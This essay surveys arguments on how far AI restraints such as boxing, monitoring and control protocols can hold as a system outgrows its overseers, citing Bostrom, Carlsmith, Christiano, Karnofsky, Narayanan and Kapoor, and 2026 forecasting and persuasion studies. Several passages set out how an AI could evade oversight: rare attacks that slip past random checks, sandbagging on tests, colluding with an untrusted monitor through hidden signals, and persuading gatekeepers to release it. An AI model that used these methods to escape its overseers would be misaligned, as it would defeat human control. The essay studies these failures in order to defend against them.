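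A more capable AI would presumably be better at hiding a defection, so its estimate of the risk should fall as the gap widens. This restraint would become unreliable once that estimate drops below about 2%, and nobody knows how large a gap that would take. Bostrom himself doubted the scheme, partly because the AI might distrust the people in charge of the codes or worry that someone would replace them.

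His doubts about other restraints also grow with the system's ability. He thought, for example, that a superintelligent mind could work out a great deal even if developers gave it only facts about peptide chemistry.

He therefore gave restraints a supporting role. Unless people mean to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they will eventually have to give it goals they find acceptable. Restraints can't replace that work, but they can protect people while they learn how to do it, and can add some protection if the goals turn out slightly wrong.

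In a 2015 talk, Bostrom said of the superintelligent genie in its bottle, "Sooner or later, it will out." His claim covers an unlimited period, over which even a small, steady risk becomes a near certainty. If restraints have a 1% chance of failing each month, they have about a 70% chance of failing within ten years. At 0.1% a month, the ten-year chance is about 11%, but the restraints will still fail eventually.

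The box could hold forever if the risk of failure falls fast enough. If the risk is 5% in the first year and halves every year after that, the box has about a 90% chance of never failing. For the risk to fall like that, the overseers would have to keep narrowing the capability gap, which they could hardly hope to do with the kind of system Bostrom had in mind.

Bostrom was assuming both a very long confinement and a very large capability gap. His remark gives little reason to expect failure if overseers need to hold a system slightly more capable than they are for two years. If the chance of failure were 0.1% a month, the box would have only about a 2% chance of failing in that period.

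### What people can do with the delay

In *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, worried that restraints mostly stall a dangerous system, but hoped that a controlled AI might still help people reach a more stable situation. She thought that if people interacted with it in the right way, such an AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared their goals. She mentioned a scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano for using an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problems safely.

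Whether the worry or the hope is right matters a lot if other developers are close behind. Suppose a careful developer needs five more years to learn how to set an AI's goals, and has a box that would hold for ten. If a less careful rival is three years behind, the box provides only three useful years. The delay is long enough only if the boxed system can help cut the research to under three years or help persuade the rival to wait.

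A political scientist commenting on Grace's post thought that people in the discussion often forgot about such rivals. They wrote about what "we" should do, as if all developers would be equally careful, when states, and even security agencies within one country, would be competing with each other.

An AI could be used to restrain rivals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same ability, so an ordinary system one level above it would probably exist by the time it was ready. He conceded that an enormous, coordinated worldwide project might avoid this, but doubted that such coordination was feasible.

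### Cutting the power and changing the program

Clegg and Kelly both thought this discussion underrated simple remedies, such as cutting the AI's power (Clegg) or reprogramming it (Kelly). *Superintelligence 13* quotes Kelly at length. He argued that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and that there would be "tons of scrutiny" when one did. He thought it highly improbable that engineers would build an AI nobody could alter, since this would be impractical and wouldn't help even a malicious builder. He considered an AI locking people out on its own initiative among the least likely possibilities, and couldn't see what it would gain. He also pointed out that evolution had made human minds hard to reprogram from within, and that AI systems might need the same protection from themselves.

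The strength of Clegg's remedy, cutting the power, is that it works however large the capability gap is, provided the system runs on a single known machine. A wall around a system without limbs also holds however clever the system is.

A larger gap does affect whether anyone uses the switch in time. Both men assumed that overseers would notice a problem while they could still act, though Bostrom had turned to other methods because he thought overseers couldn't rely on watching a system's behaviour. Kelly expected people to correct an AI after it made a bad decision, which works if they can see the decision and survive it, but not if the system behaves well until it can do something irreversible. His argument about motive is also weak, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since the change would make it less likely to achieve the original one.

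Even overseers who notice a problem may not switch the system off. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people wouldn't dare to turn it off. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation would be a form of genocide if the systems in it are conscious, so he preferred to slow the simulation down.

If the system has already spread, shutting down one power station won't be enough. Another commenter on Grace's post imagined stopping such an AI by switching off every computer and network in a global blackout lasting days, and expected millions of deaths and years of economic depression. Overseers would want to be very sure before doing this, and a capable system could use their hesitation to gain time.

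Clegg and Kelly's argument is stronger when the capability gap is small. A system about as capable as its overseers will probably make mistakes they can see, and it may not be able to copy itself elsewhere before they react. Clegg and Kelly's remedies could work well in that case, but only if someone is watching closely and has the authority to act.

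## The view that restraints can hold a useful system at and somewhat above human level

Clegg and Kelly assumed that overseers would notice trouble in time to cut the power or change the program. Several later writers have tried to work out when that assumption fails. They accept that restraints alone couldn't hold a vastly superior system, but they think earlier writers dismissed restraints on weaker systems too quickly.

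Joe Carlsmith makes this case at the greatest length. His *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) traces the traditional distrust of boxing AI systems to the belief that a superintelligence would have too many sophisticated ways out. He mostly shares that belief, but he thinks a roughly human-level system would have far fewer ways out, and he considers restraining such systems "one of humanity's most promising paths forward".

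### Strategies people can't foresee and strategies they can't see

Carlsmith counts an AI's strategy for gaining power as superhuman if people couldn't have thought of it, or couldn't recognise it as dangerous while the AI was carrying it out. A strategy can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose an AI that keeps a company's accounts tries to steal from the company. It might invent a trick that no auditor has thought of, but that involves moving a large sum to an unknown bank account. The auditors couldn't have blocked the trick in advance, but they can see the money leaving and freeze the account. Or the AI might spread the theft over thousands of payments that each look like ordinary business. The auditors could then read every payment and approve them all.

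A strategy that people can't foresee gets past the precautions they set up beforehand, but their monitoring may still catch it. If they can't detect it either, nothing they do on their own will reliably stop it. Carlsmith writes that if people can at least detect every strategy open to a system, the problem as he frames it goes away. So on his account, restraints reach the failure threshold when a system first has a strategy that its overseers can't recognise in progress. He doesn't say how large a capability gap that takes, but he is more specific than Yudkowsky and Bostrom about what has to change for restraints to fail.

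The distinction also weakens one of the pessimists' arguments, Arbital's point about Deep Blue that a weaker player can't predict a stronger player's moves. Overseers don't have to predict an AI's moves if they can see each one and stop it. Carlsmith thinks this is a real advantage, because recognising a bad action as it happens is much easier than finding and closing every way out ahead of time. The chess example also gives the pessimists some support, since a weaker player often sees a threat only when it is too late to stop it.

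Carlsmith admits that overseers can fail even without a capability gap. He imagines two equally skilled robbers, one hired to protect a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The defender may realise that there are countless ways to take the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late. He could think of any one of them but can't block them all. A restraint that can be evaded in so many ways would be unreliable even against a system no cleverer than its overseers, so Carlsmith's hopes depend on an environment much simpler than the museum.

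### Four problems for overseers

Carlsmith lists four problems that can defeat overseers even if they would recognize a dangerous action when they saw one. One is that oversight may be too scarce, because checking every action takes too much time, money or computing power. If an AI needs only five bad actions to escape, and the overseers check one action in a thousand at random, the chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. To catch the AI 95% of the time, they would have to check about 45% of its actions.

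Overseers could check every action at first and fewer later, but the AI can respond by attacking only rarely. Suppose it starts an attack on one action in a million, chosen at random. If the overseers check its first 10,000 actions, they have about a 1% chance of seeing an attack. The AI will almost certainly attack at least once in the next five million actions.

Oversight may also be too slow. If an escape takes 1,000 bad actions, checking one in a thousand will catch at least one of them about 63% of the time. But that won't help if the AI performs all of them within a few minutes and no one responds to the alarm until the next morning. Carlsmith also mentions cases where overseers notice in time but have no safe way to stop. An army that sees its AI systems beginning a takeover during a war may not be able to switch them off without losing to the enemy.

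These failures would let an AI much less intelligent than its overseers escape as often as a clever one, as long as it knew which actions to take. Carlsmith considers scarcity and slowness less fundamental than the other problems he describes, because people can largely fix them by spending more on computing power, if they have AI systems they trust to do the checking.

The other two problems get worse as the gap grows. One is that the AI may work against its overseers. It may deliberately do badly on tests so that people underestimate it ("sandbagging"), and AI systems that help with oversight may approve bad actions or leave security holes open. The other is that people can't follow an AI's reasoning well enough to tell what it is planning, and a superhuman system's reasoning may be even harder to follow.

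Carlsmith suggests a partial remedy for sandbagging. Developers can often use a system's training and the performance of other systems to predict how well it should do, so a result far below the prediction would be suspicious. This should work best for a system that resembles earlier ones, because developers can predict its performance more accurately.

### AI systems that can help but can't take over

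Carlsmith defined his "sweet spot" in an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025). A system in this range is capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with the risks from AI, but has no option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Disempowering humanity means taking control of the world away from people. He counts something as an option only if it has a non-trivial chance of success, so a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of taking control could still be in the range.

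The top of this range isn't the same as the point at which undetectable strategies appear. A system might have an undetectable way to steal a little money long before it has one to take over the world. Or it might take over by a method that everyone can see but nobody can respond to in time. Carlsmith uses both markers without claiming that they coincide. Someone who mainly fears a global takeover could therefore set the failure threshold higher than someone who wants to prevent every serious crime.

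Because the definition includes people's precautions, stronger precautions can raise the top of the range. Better computer security, for example, could remove options that a system would otherwise have, and AI systems could help build it. The bottom can move too. Carlsmith notes that helping people coordinate might require a less capable system than alignment research does.

Research on controlling untrusted AI, associated mainly with Redwood Research, aims to get useful work safely from early, roughly human-level systems even if they are trying to cause harm. Carlsmith adds that the systems' work could let people rely less on restraints.

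People could also widen the range without new restraints by becoming more capable themselves. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders believed as of early 2024 that humanity should first enhance its own intelligence and then have the enhanced people work on alignment. But Carlsmith expects this to take a long time, during which everyone would probably have to hold back from building more capable AI.

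He doesn't assume the sweet spot exists. AI systems capable enough to help that much may also be capable enough to take over. Or the range may exist but be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it, or they may be unable to get systems within it to do the work. He also understands why people would distrust a plan to advance quickly to the edge of danger and stop at the last moment. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* made a related objection. Progress could be gradual and predictable up to the first system capable of research on its own, and the hard part would be stopping there, before it becomes significantly more competent than people.

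### Paying an AI to behave

Carlsmith also discusses rewards, which Bostrom counted as a form of capability control. Overseers could offer an AI something it wants, such as some computing power, in return for cooperating or admitting that its goals aren't what people intended. Carlsmith thinks this is most promising with weaker systems. A system that could easily seize all the world's computers has little reason to cooperate in return for a few of them, but one that would probably fail if it tried might prefer the certain reward.

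One part of the scheme may work better as the gap grows. The AI has to believe that people will keep their promise, and Carlsmith expects a more capable system to be better at telling whether they will, so truthful offers would become more convincing and false ones less so. That doesn't help if the AI wants more than people can give it. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems with modest or short-term wants, so this restraint depends on the AI's goals more than a physical barrier does.

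### Trusted and untrusted help

Carlsmith thinks people would need superhuman help to restrain a superintelligent system. He considers it "extremely plausible" that such a system would have strategies people could neither foresee nor recognise in progress, and blocking a strategy requires doing one or the other. Weakening the system until it had no such strategies would not solve the problem, because it would no longer be superintelligent.

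This help wouldn't have to come from another superintelligent agent, because a combination of narrower or less capable AI systems, perhaps working with people, might produce superhuman oversight. Carlsmith cares most about whether people can trust the helpers. Following a distinction Greenblatt and his colleagues made in 2024, he calls help trusted if people can assume it isn't scheming against their safety efforts, and untrusted if they can't. His examples of trusted help are people and very weak AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. His example of untrusted help is a second copy of the AI they are trying to watch.

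The AI systems that people can most easily trust are the least capable ones. A second copy of an AI, used to monitor the first, is equally capable but may have the same goals, and the two could then cooperate against their human overseers. The gap that matters for the failure threshold is therefore the one between the AI and its trusted overseers.

Carlsmith describes several ways to make collusion harder. Overseers can limit communication between the two systems, reword messages to destroy hidden signals, or have trusted people and systems check some of the same work. They can also plant fake attacks in the material the untrusted overseer reviews and see whether it reports them.

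Fake attacks are a better test of an untrusted overseer than of the AI it watches. The watched AI can ignore almost every opportunity to attack, real or fake, and still succeed if it acts on a single real one. An overseer helping the watched AI must let that attack through. If the overseer can't tell real attacks from fake ones, it must either report the real attack or approve the fakes too and reveal that it is untrustworthy.

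Even so, Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted help against a superintelligence "extremely dicey". A superintelligence with escape plans that people can't recognise could probably also collude with its untrusted overseer in ways they can't recognise. People would need superhuman help to detect the collusion, and if that help were also untrusted, it might join in.

He thinks such measures may have some value, though he wouldn't base a safety plan on them. They might force a superintelligence to collude without communicating, and to succeed on its first attempt, in some way that other AI systems had looked for and missed. That could reduce its chances of success and perhaps its willingness to try.

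Carlsmith thinks that even occasional access to expensive, trusted superintelligent help would be a significant advantage, just as occasional human checks are useful with weaker systems. Such help would be hard to get, and whether trust can pass up a chain of increasingly capable overseers remains an open question. He therefore wants people to rely on restraints only temporarily, while early systems help them learn how to set an AI's goals. He thinks they will probably need to make real progress on goals well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

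### Christiano on the order of events

Paul Christiano puts the threshold in a similar place, but for different reasons. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, Christiano (2022) agreed that if incredibly powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future. He also expected AI to become wildly superhuman eventually, with probably no major technical obstacle around human level and not much time between weak systems and very strong ones.

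Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become, including for alignment research, before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected systems to start helping in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could do that, he expected them to be able to greatly speed up alignment work too. He therefore thought AI would become dangerous at a higher level of capability than the level at which it became really useful, but he didn't say how far above human level either would be.

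One of his reasons was that AI systems are fast and cheap to run, so they could transform the world before they understood most of it better than people do, and while they were still worse than people in many important ways. He also claimed at first that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete by that stage, but he withdrew this after a commenter questioned it. He still thought that the AI systems' contribution might be large compared with people's.

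This reason helps his case less than it first seems, because speed also makes a system harder to watch, as in Vinge's thought experiment. Slowing the system down would make it less useful. A system that is useful because it is fast could therefore be closer to the failure threshold than we would expect from its modest understanding.

Christiano also argued that checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. If so, people could use work they couldn't have done themselves, and the failure threshold would be some way above human level. But most of the experience behind this claim comes from checking researchers who want to get the right answer, and a hostile AI might try to make a bad result look good. Christiano is well aware of this problem. In the same post, he cites an Alignment Research Center report on ways alignment can fail, including an AI that tampers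 with its sensors so subtly that people couldn't recognise it even after a very long examination. So he must expect checking to become unreliable eventually, but he claims that useful systems will come first.

Christiano's most original argument is about which skills AI systems would develop first. Yudkowsky expected that by the time they could make a decisive contribution, they would also be very good at manipulating people, so having them debate in front of human judges would be pointless. Christiano replied that systems with a human-like mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, in either order. But he thought research would be favored because developers would train the systems mainly for it and give them tools for it, and many systems would work on it together. He also very weakly expected AI to have a natural advantage in research, because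 it is less like the tasks people evolved for than persuasion is.

If Christiano is right, a system could be far better than its overseers at research but hardly better at persuasion. A restraint that depends on people resisting persuasion would then survive a large gap in research ability. However, the argument doesn't cover escapes that use research skills, and breaking into computers may be closer to engineering than to persuasion.

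### Karnofsky on human-like systems

Holden Karnofsky has been less willing to say which conclusion the arguments support. His blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes, 2022) distinguishes "human-like" AI systems from ones with capabilities far beyond people's. He hoped that a few methods might keep the human-like systems safe, but he compared planning for systems beyond that level to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

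The methods could fail if AI systems coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless, or if they understand people well enough to know exactly which words would get them to do what the AI wants. The systems might also alter their own internal workings to mislead anyone trying to read them, or reason with concepts that people couldn't grasp in centuries. The first change is the collusion that worries Carlsmith, and the last would produce strategies that people can't recognise. Karnofsky didn't estimate how far above human level any of these changes would occur.

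He had three main reasons for hope below that point. The first was "digital neuroscience", his term for the possibility that researchers might learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to find out directly what it was aiming at. He put the chance of basic success at around 50% if people had less than a decade before AI transformed the world. Second, developers could make a system narrow, such as one that helps with alignment research but doesn't understand human psychology well enough to manipulate anyone. Third, they could reward AI auditors for finding the problems that another system tries to hide. A powerful system would then have to fool the people in charge and several different AI systems, some of which might be hard for it to predict.

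Karnofsky illustrated the risk with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest and some want to steal the money. The child might manage by having the candidates criticise each other and checking only simple facts, but the argument might also become too complicated for a child to follow. He called the outcome "genuinely uncertain". The gap between a child and an adult is much larger than the one between an average engineer and a very good one, so his uncertainty about the larger gap gives some reason for hope about the smaller one.

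His later post, *Success without dignity*, suggests that even basic auditing might make some kinds of misbehaviour hard to get away with, "especially for merely human-level-ish AI". Training might then favour systems that don't attempt it. On this view, a restraint that holds during training could also improve the system's goals, which would make the restraint less necessary later. But this depends on catching most attempts, because training that rewards successful cheating would have the opposite effect.

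Systems at Karnofsky's "human-like" level could still be dangerous. He argued that if people used them throughout the economy, the systems could copy themselves until they outnumbered people or had more resources. A restraint that can hold one human-level system, or a hundred, might not hold a hundred million. The view that restraints can work at and somewhat above human level is therefore most plausible when overseers control how many systems there are and what they can access.

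### Judgement and measurement

None of the three writers based his view on measurements. Christiano described his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument". Karnofsky wrote that nobody yet had much sense of how the hopes and difficulties would balance out, and he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith gave more of an argument, but its most important premise, that the strategies of human-level systems will be limited enough for people to detect, is also a judgement.

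Carlsmith explains how people could test the restraints with red teams. For a roughly human-level AI, skilled people can make up much of the team, and they can often attack the real environment without much danger. If an escape would take five steps, the team can try each step separately, so that succeeding at one never lets anything out.

The same test is much less informative above human level. A red team of people can't show what a superhuman system would find, and an untrusted superhuman red team might hold back its best attacks. Testing in a copy of the environment doesn't solve this, because the copy may lack some feature that nobody realised a very capable system could exploit. So measurement can show that a restraint holds near human level, but the optimists have to extrapolate to claim that it holds somewhat above that level. The extrapolation is riskier if, as Karnofsky warned,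 methods that work on human-like systems could fail silently on more capable ones. Overseers would then see the same clean record whether or not the restraint still held.

It is also unclear how careful a company the failure threshold assumes. Commenting on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, the researcher John Wentworth pointed out that the most capable AI a company could safely use if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could safely use with realistic coordination among its staff. Both may differ from the most capable one it actually manages to use without disaster. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such distinctions deliberately, to keep his framework simple. That is reasonable, but it makes the threshold hard to use. A pessimist thinking about actual companies and an optimist thinking about careful ones could agree about every restraint and still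 put the threshold in different places.

Carlsmith writes that AI systems which aren't fully superintelligent might still come up with strategies that people can't detect, especially because their abilities will probably be uneven rather than human-level across the board. Of his concessions, this one most weakens his view of where restraints stop working. If one outstanding skill, such as finding flaws in software, is enough to produce an attack that people can't recognise, the system has crossed his failure threshold while still being human-level on average.

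## The view that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns against restraints

Carlsmith, Christiano and Karnofsky put the failure threshold higher than Yudkowsky does, but all four expect a wide enough capability gap to defeat restraints. Some sceptics accept that an AI system might become far more intelligent than its overseers but doubt that the extra intelligence would make it much better at achieving its goals. If they are right, *P(g)*, the chance that a restraint holds at a given gap, might level off well above zero, and some restraints might have no failure threshold.

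### Limits on prediction

One reason to think extra intelligence brings diminishing returns is that some things can't be predicted far ahead, however clever the predictor. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos would limit what a mind bound by the laws of physics could foresee, even if it had unlimited computing power and memory.

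In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Every instrument has limited precision, and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so every forecast starts with some error. The forecast is good for a while and then becomes worthless. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than a guess based on local historical records.

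Better measurement does little to extend a forecast. Suppose errors double every day, and a forecast with a starting error of *e* becomes useless when its error reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days, and a million times more precisely adds about twenty. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit of weather forecasting at about 15 days. At this rate of error growth, extending a forecast from ten days to 15 would take 32 times the precision.

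The example depends heavily on how fast errors grow. If they doubled once a year, a thousandfold improvement would extend predictions by ten years. Heninger and Johnson give no doubling time for human behaviour, which is what an AI would most need to predict if it tried to persuade people to release it. They report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but that researchers don't know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. They think it likely that some important aspects of behaviour are unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person.

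An AI in a box may not need that kind of control, because it needs a gatekeeper to give in only once and can adjust to each reply. Heninger and Johnson also grant that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its path. Suppose an appeal works on one person in ten, and the AI can't tell which. It would probably fail against any particular gatekeeper. But if any of 30 employees could release the AI, and each responded independently, at least one would give in about 96% of the time.

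Unpredictability can also help overseers directly. The random checks that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for an oracle work only if the oracle can't predict which answers people will check. If overseers use physical noise, such as radioactive decay, to choose the answers, the AI can't predict the choice however intelligent it is, though it might still tamper with the device or with the people who read the results.

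### How far above human experts a mind could get

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepted that the limits are real but saw no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence came from a long contest in forecasting world events. The best entrants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days away. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

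This is hard to reconcile with an error that doubles every day. At that rate, forecasting 200 days further ahead would require starting with an error about 10⁶⁰ times smaller, and no human forecaster is that much better than another. So the weather example is probably a poor guide to politics, at least for the kinds of question in the contest.

Sotala thought an AI could improve on the superforecasters, because people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, and a system with more working memory could handle many more. He also noted that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until people developed modern meteorology, so a more capable mind might be able to predict things that look unpredictable to us. Human intelligence is limited by things like the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits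 of intelligence ran out at the same point. There is probably room for useful intelligence above the human level, but this argument doesn't show how much.

His reply about planning is more relevant to restraints. He agreed that no AI could make a single plan for every possibility. But in most games, a strong player can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, and still beats a novice by reacting better as the game goes on. Similarly, an AI that wants to escape needs to find only one weakness in its restraints, which it can do without forecasting the whole world.

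Many of those weaknesses are in software, which engineers design to behave predictably. Sotala listed software security among the fields an AI could master largely from existing material, with little interaction with the outside world. The limits on prediction might therefore offer some protection against an AI that has to manage a person's behaviour for months, but almost none against an AI looking for a bug.

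### Power and what it depends on

Hanson expected shared institutions to keep AI systems peaceful whatever their values. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also play down intelligence. They argue that power matters instead, and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, Yudkowsky's comparison between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* is a poor guide to what an AI could do.

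Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they have much more faith in stopping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power than in giving powerful systems the right goals, which is nearly the reverse of the doctrine that favors the right goals over restraints.

The restraints they propose come mostly from ordinary engineering. Developers can limit a system to the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful competitor.

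How well this view holds depends on the task. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent thinking and 80 spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over 80 days. But a 100-day search for flaws in a program might involve 95 days of thinking and five of waiting, and the faster mind would finish that in about five days.

Sotala discusses a similar argument by Bill Hibbard, who held that an AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world. Sotala replies that recorded material can also provide feedback. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents, and they guess each move before looking it up. He concedes that physics would probably require new experiments. Overseers could therefore slow a system's progress in physics or in understanding people by keeping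 it away from laboratories and the internet, but this would slow its progress in mathematics or programming much less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a large capability gap would open. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They admit that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like that. Where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automated tools and keep control of the overall system.

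This runs into Carlsmith's problem of trusted and untrusted help. If overseers can trust only weaker systems, the gap comes back.

Narayanan and Kapoor's history of technology also gives the pessimists some support. If modern people are, in a sense, "superintelligent" compared with people before technology, as they write, then groups with the same brains can differ enormously in power, as in the air conditioner example. But people needed materials, institutions and a lot of time to build up that advantage, and overseers can deny all of these to an AI for a while. The diminishing-returns argument is therefore most convincing for a system that still has little access to the world, and much less reassuring for one that companies have already given control of networks, money and laboratories.

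### Whether improvement gets harder

Extra intelligence would also matter less if each improvement to an AI were harder to make than the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that ideas improve nearly as fast. Most researchers have used the same basic design, the transformer, for most of the last decade. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

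If each equal step in capability takes twice as much research as the last, a thousand times as much research yields only about ten more steps. But if AI systems do the research, each step also increases the amount they can do. If each step triples that amount while the next takes only twice as much research, progress speeds up even though improvement is getting harder. So the sceptics have to show that the research needed for each step grows faster than the capacity to do it.

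Sotala reports Yudkowsky's reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so evolution didn't need exponentially more hardware for each gain in intelligence. This is good evidence against a general law of that kind, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor would credit much of it to tools and accumulated knowledge.

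Sotala also cited a long study of exceptionally able young people in the United States. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the highest quarter later got tenure at one of the country's top 50 universities, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. Extra ability evidently still helps near the top of the human range. But people compete for tenure, and a small advantage can decide who wins a competition. The same may be true of a contest between an AI and its overseers.

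Even if improvement gets harder, that mainly affects how wide the gap becomes and how soon, which Hanson and Yudkowsky have debated at length. It is no reason to think a restraint would hold once the gap exists.

### A forecast that people can check

Narayanan and Kapoor made a fairly specific forecast in a debate where most claims are hard to test. They predicted that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They thought this would apply particularly to teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

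Their reason was that both tasks involve a lot of "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove, and that people already perform close to the limit. But they said it wasn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen) and limited patience in persuasion.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup, run by a forecasting website, had hundreds of entrants, who predicted such things as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

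The conditions of the cup don't match those in the forecast very well. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and didn't compete as a team, and not all the questions were about geopolitics. The cup also covered only four months, so it couldn't test forecasts made years ahead.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides a closer test, comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points a question, which is far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The forecast, as worded, still holds, because the bots haven't outperformed a trained team. But the professionals had led by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams are now roughly equal because both are close to the limit, the bots should stop gaining. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next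 few seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about where the limit is.

There is some evidence that such a limit exists. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander discusses a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. The models may already have been close to the best anyone could do. Alexander still thought it about 70% likely that forecasting has more room for improvement than this suggests.

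Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems were being compared with a fixed human baseline.

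The condition about tools is also ambiguous. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites an experiment in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If a language model counts as a "simple automated tool", people using one get better whenever AI does, and AI may never clearly beat them. That would satisfy the forecast's wording, but would help overseers only if they could trust the tool.

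An AI planning an escape would also need to make conditional forecasts, unlike the ones in these contests. For example, it would have to predict how its overseers would react if it copied a file or asked for more access. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. The experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters.

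### AI against champion debaters and paid canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

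The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In a second experiment, 43 of them used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

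An AI moved political opinions about 50% further than elite debaters did, which shouldn't have been possible if trained people were close to the limit of persuasion. So the irreducible-error explanation looks wrong for political opinions. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy in a survey, and the forecast was about people acting against their own interests.

Another of the experiments, which came slightly closer, used 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After talking to a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person and the AI raised them by 21.3p.

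Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why a test like this wouldn't settle the matter. Of an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to donate doesn't show that an AI could persuade them to do something dangerous, and a £1 bonus is an even weaker test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That is too strong a claim about persuasion, because nobody in these experiments had to act seriously against their own interests.

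But the condition about self-interest may matter less for overseers, because an AI could convince a gatekeeper that releasing it is a good idea. It might describe the diseases it would cure, as Chalmers imagined. That is closer to changing an opinion, which the AI in the experiments did well. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

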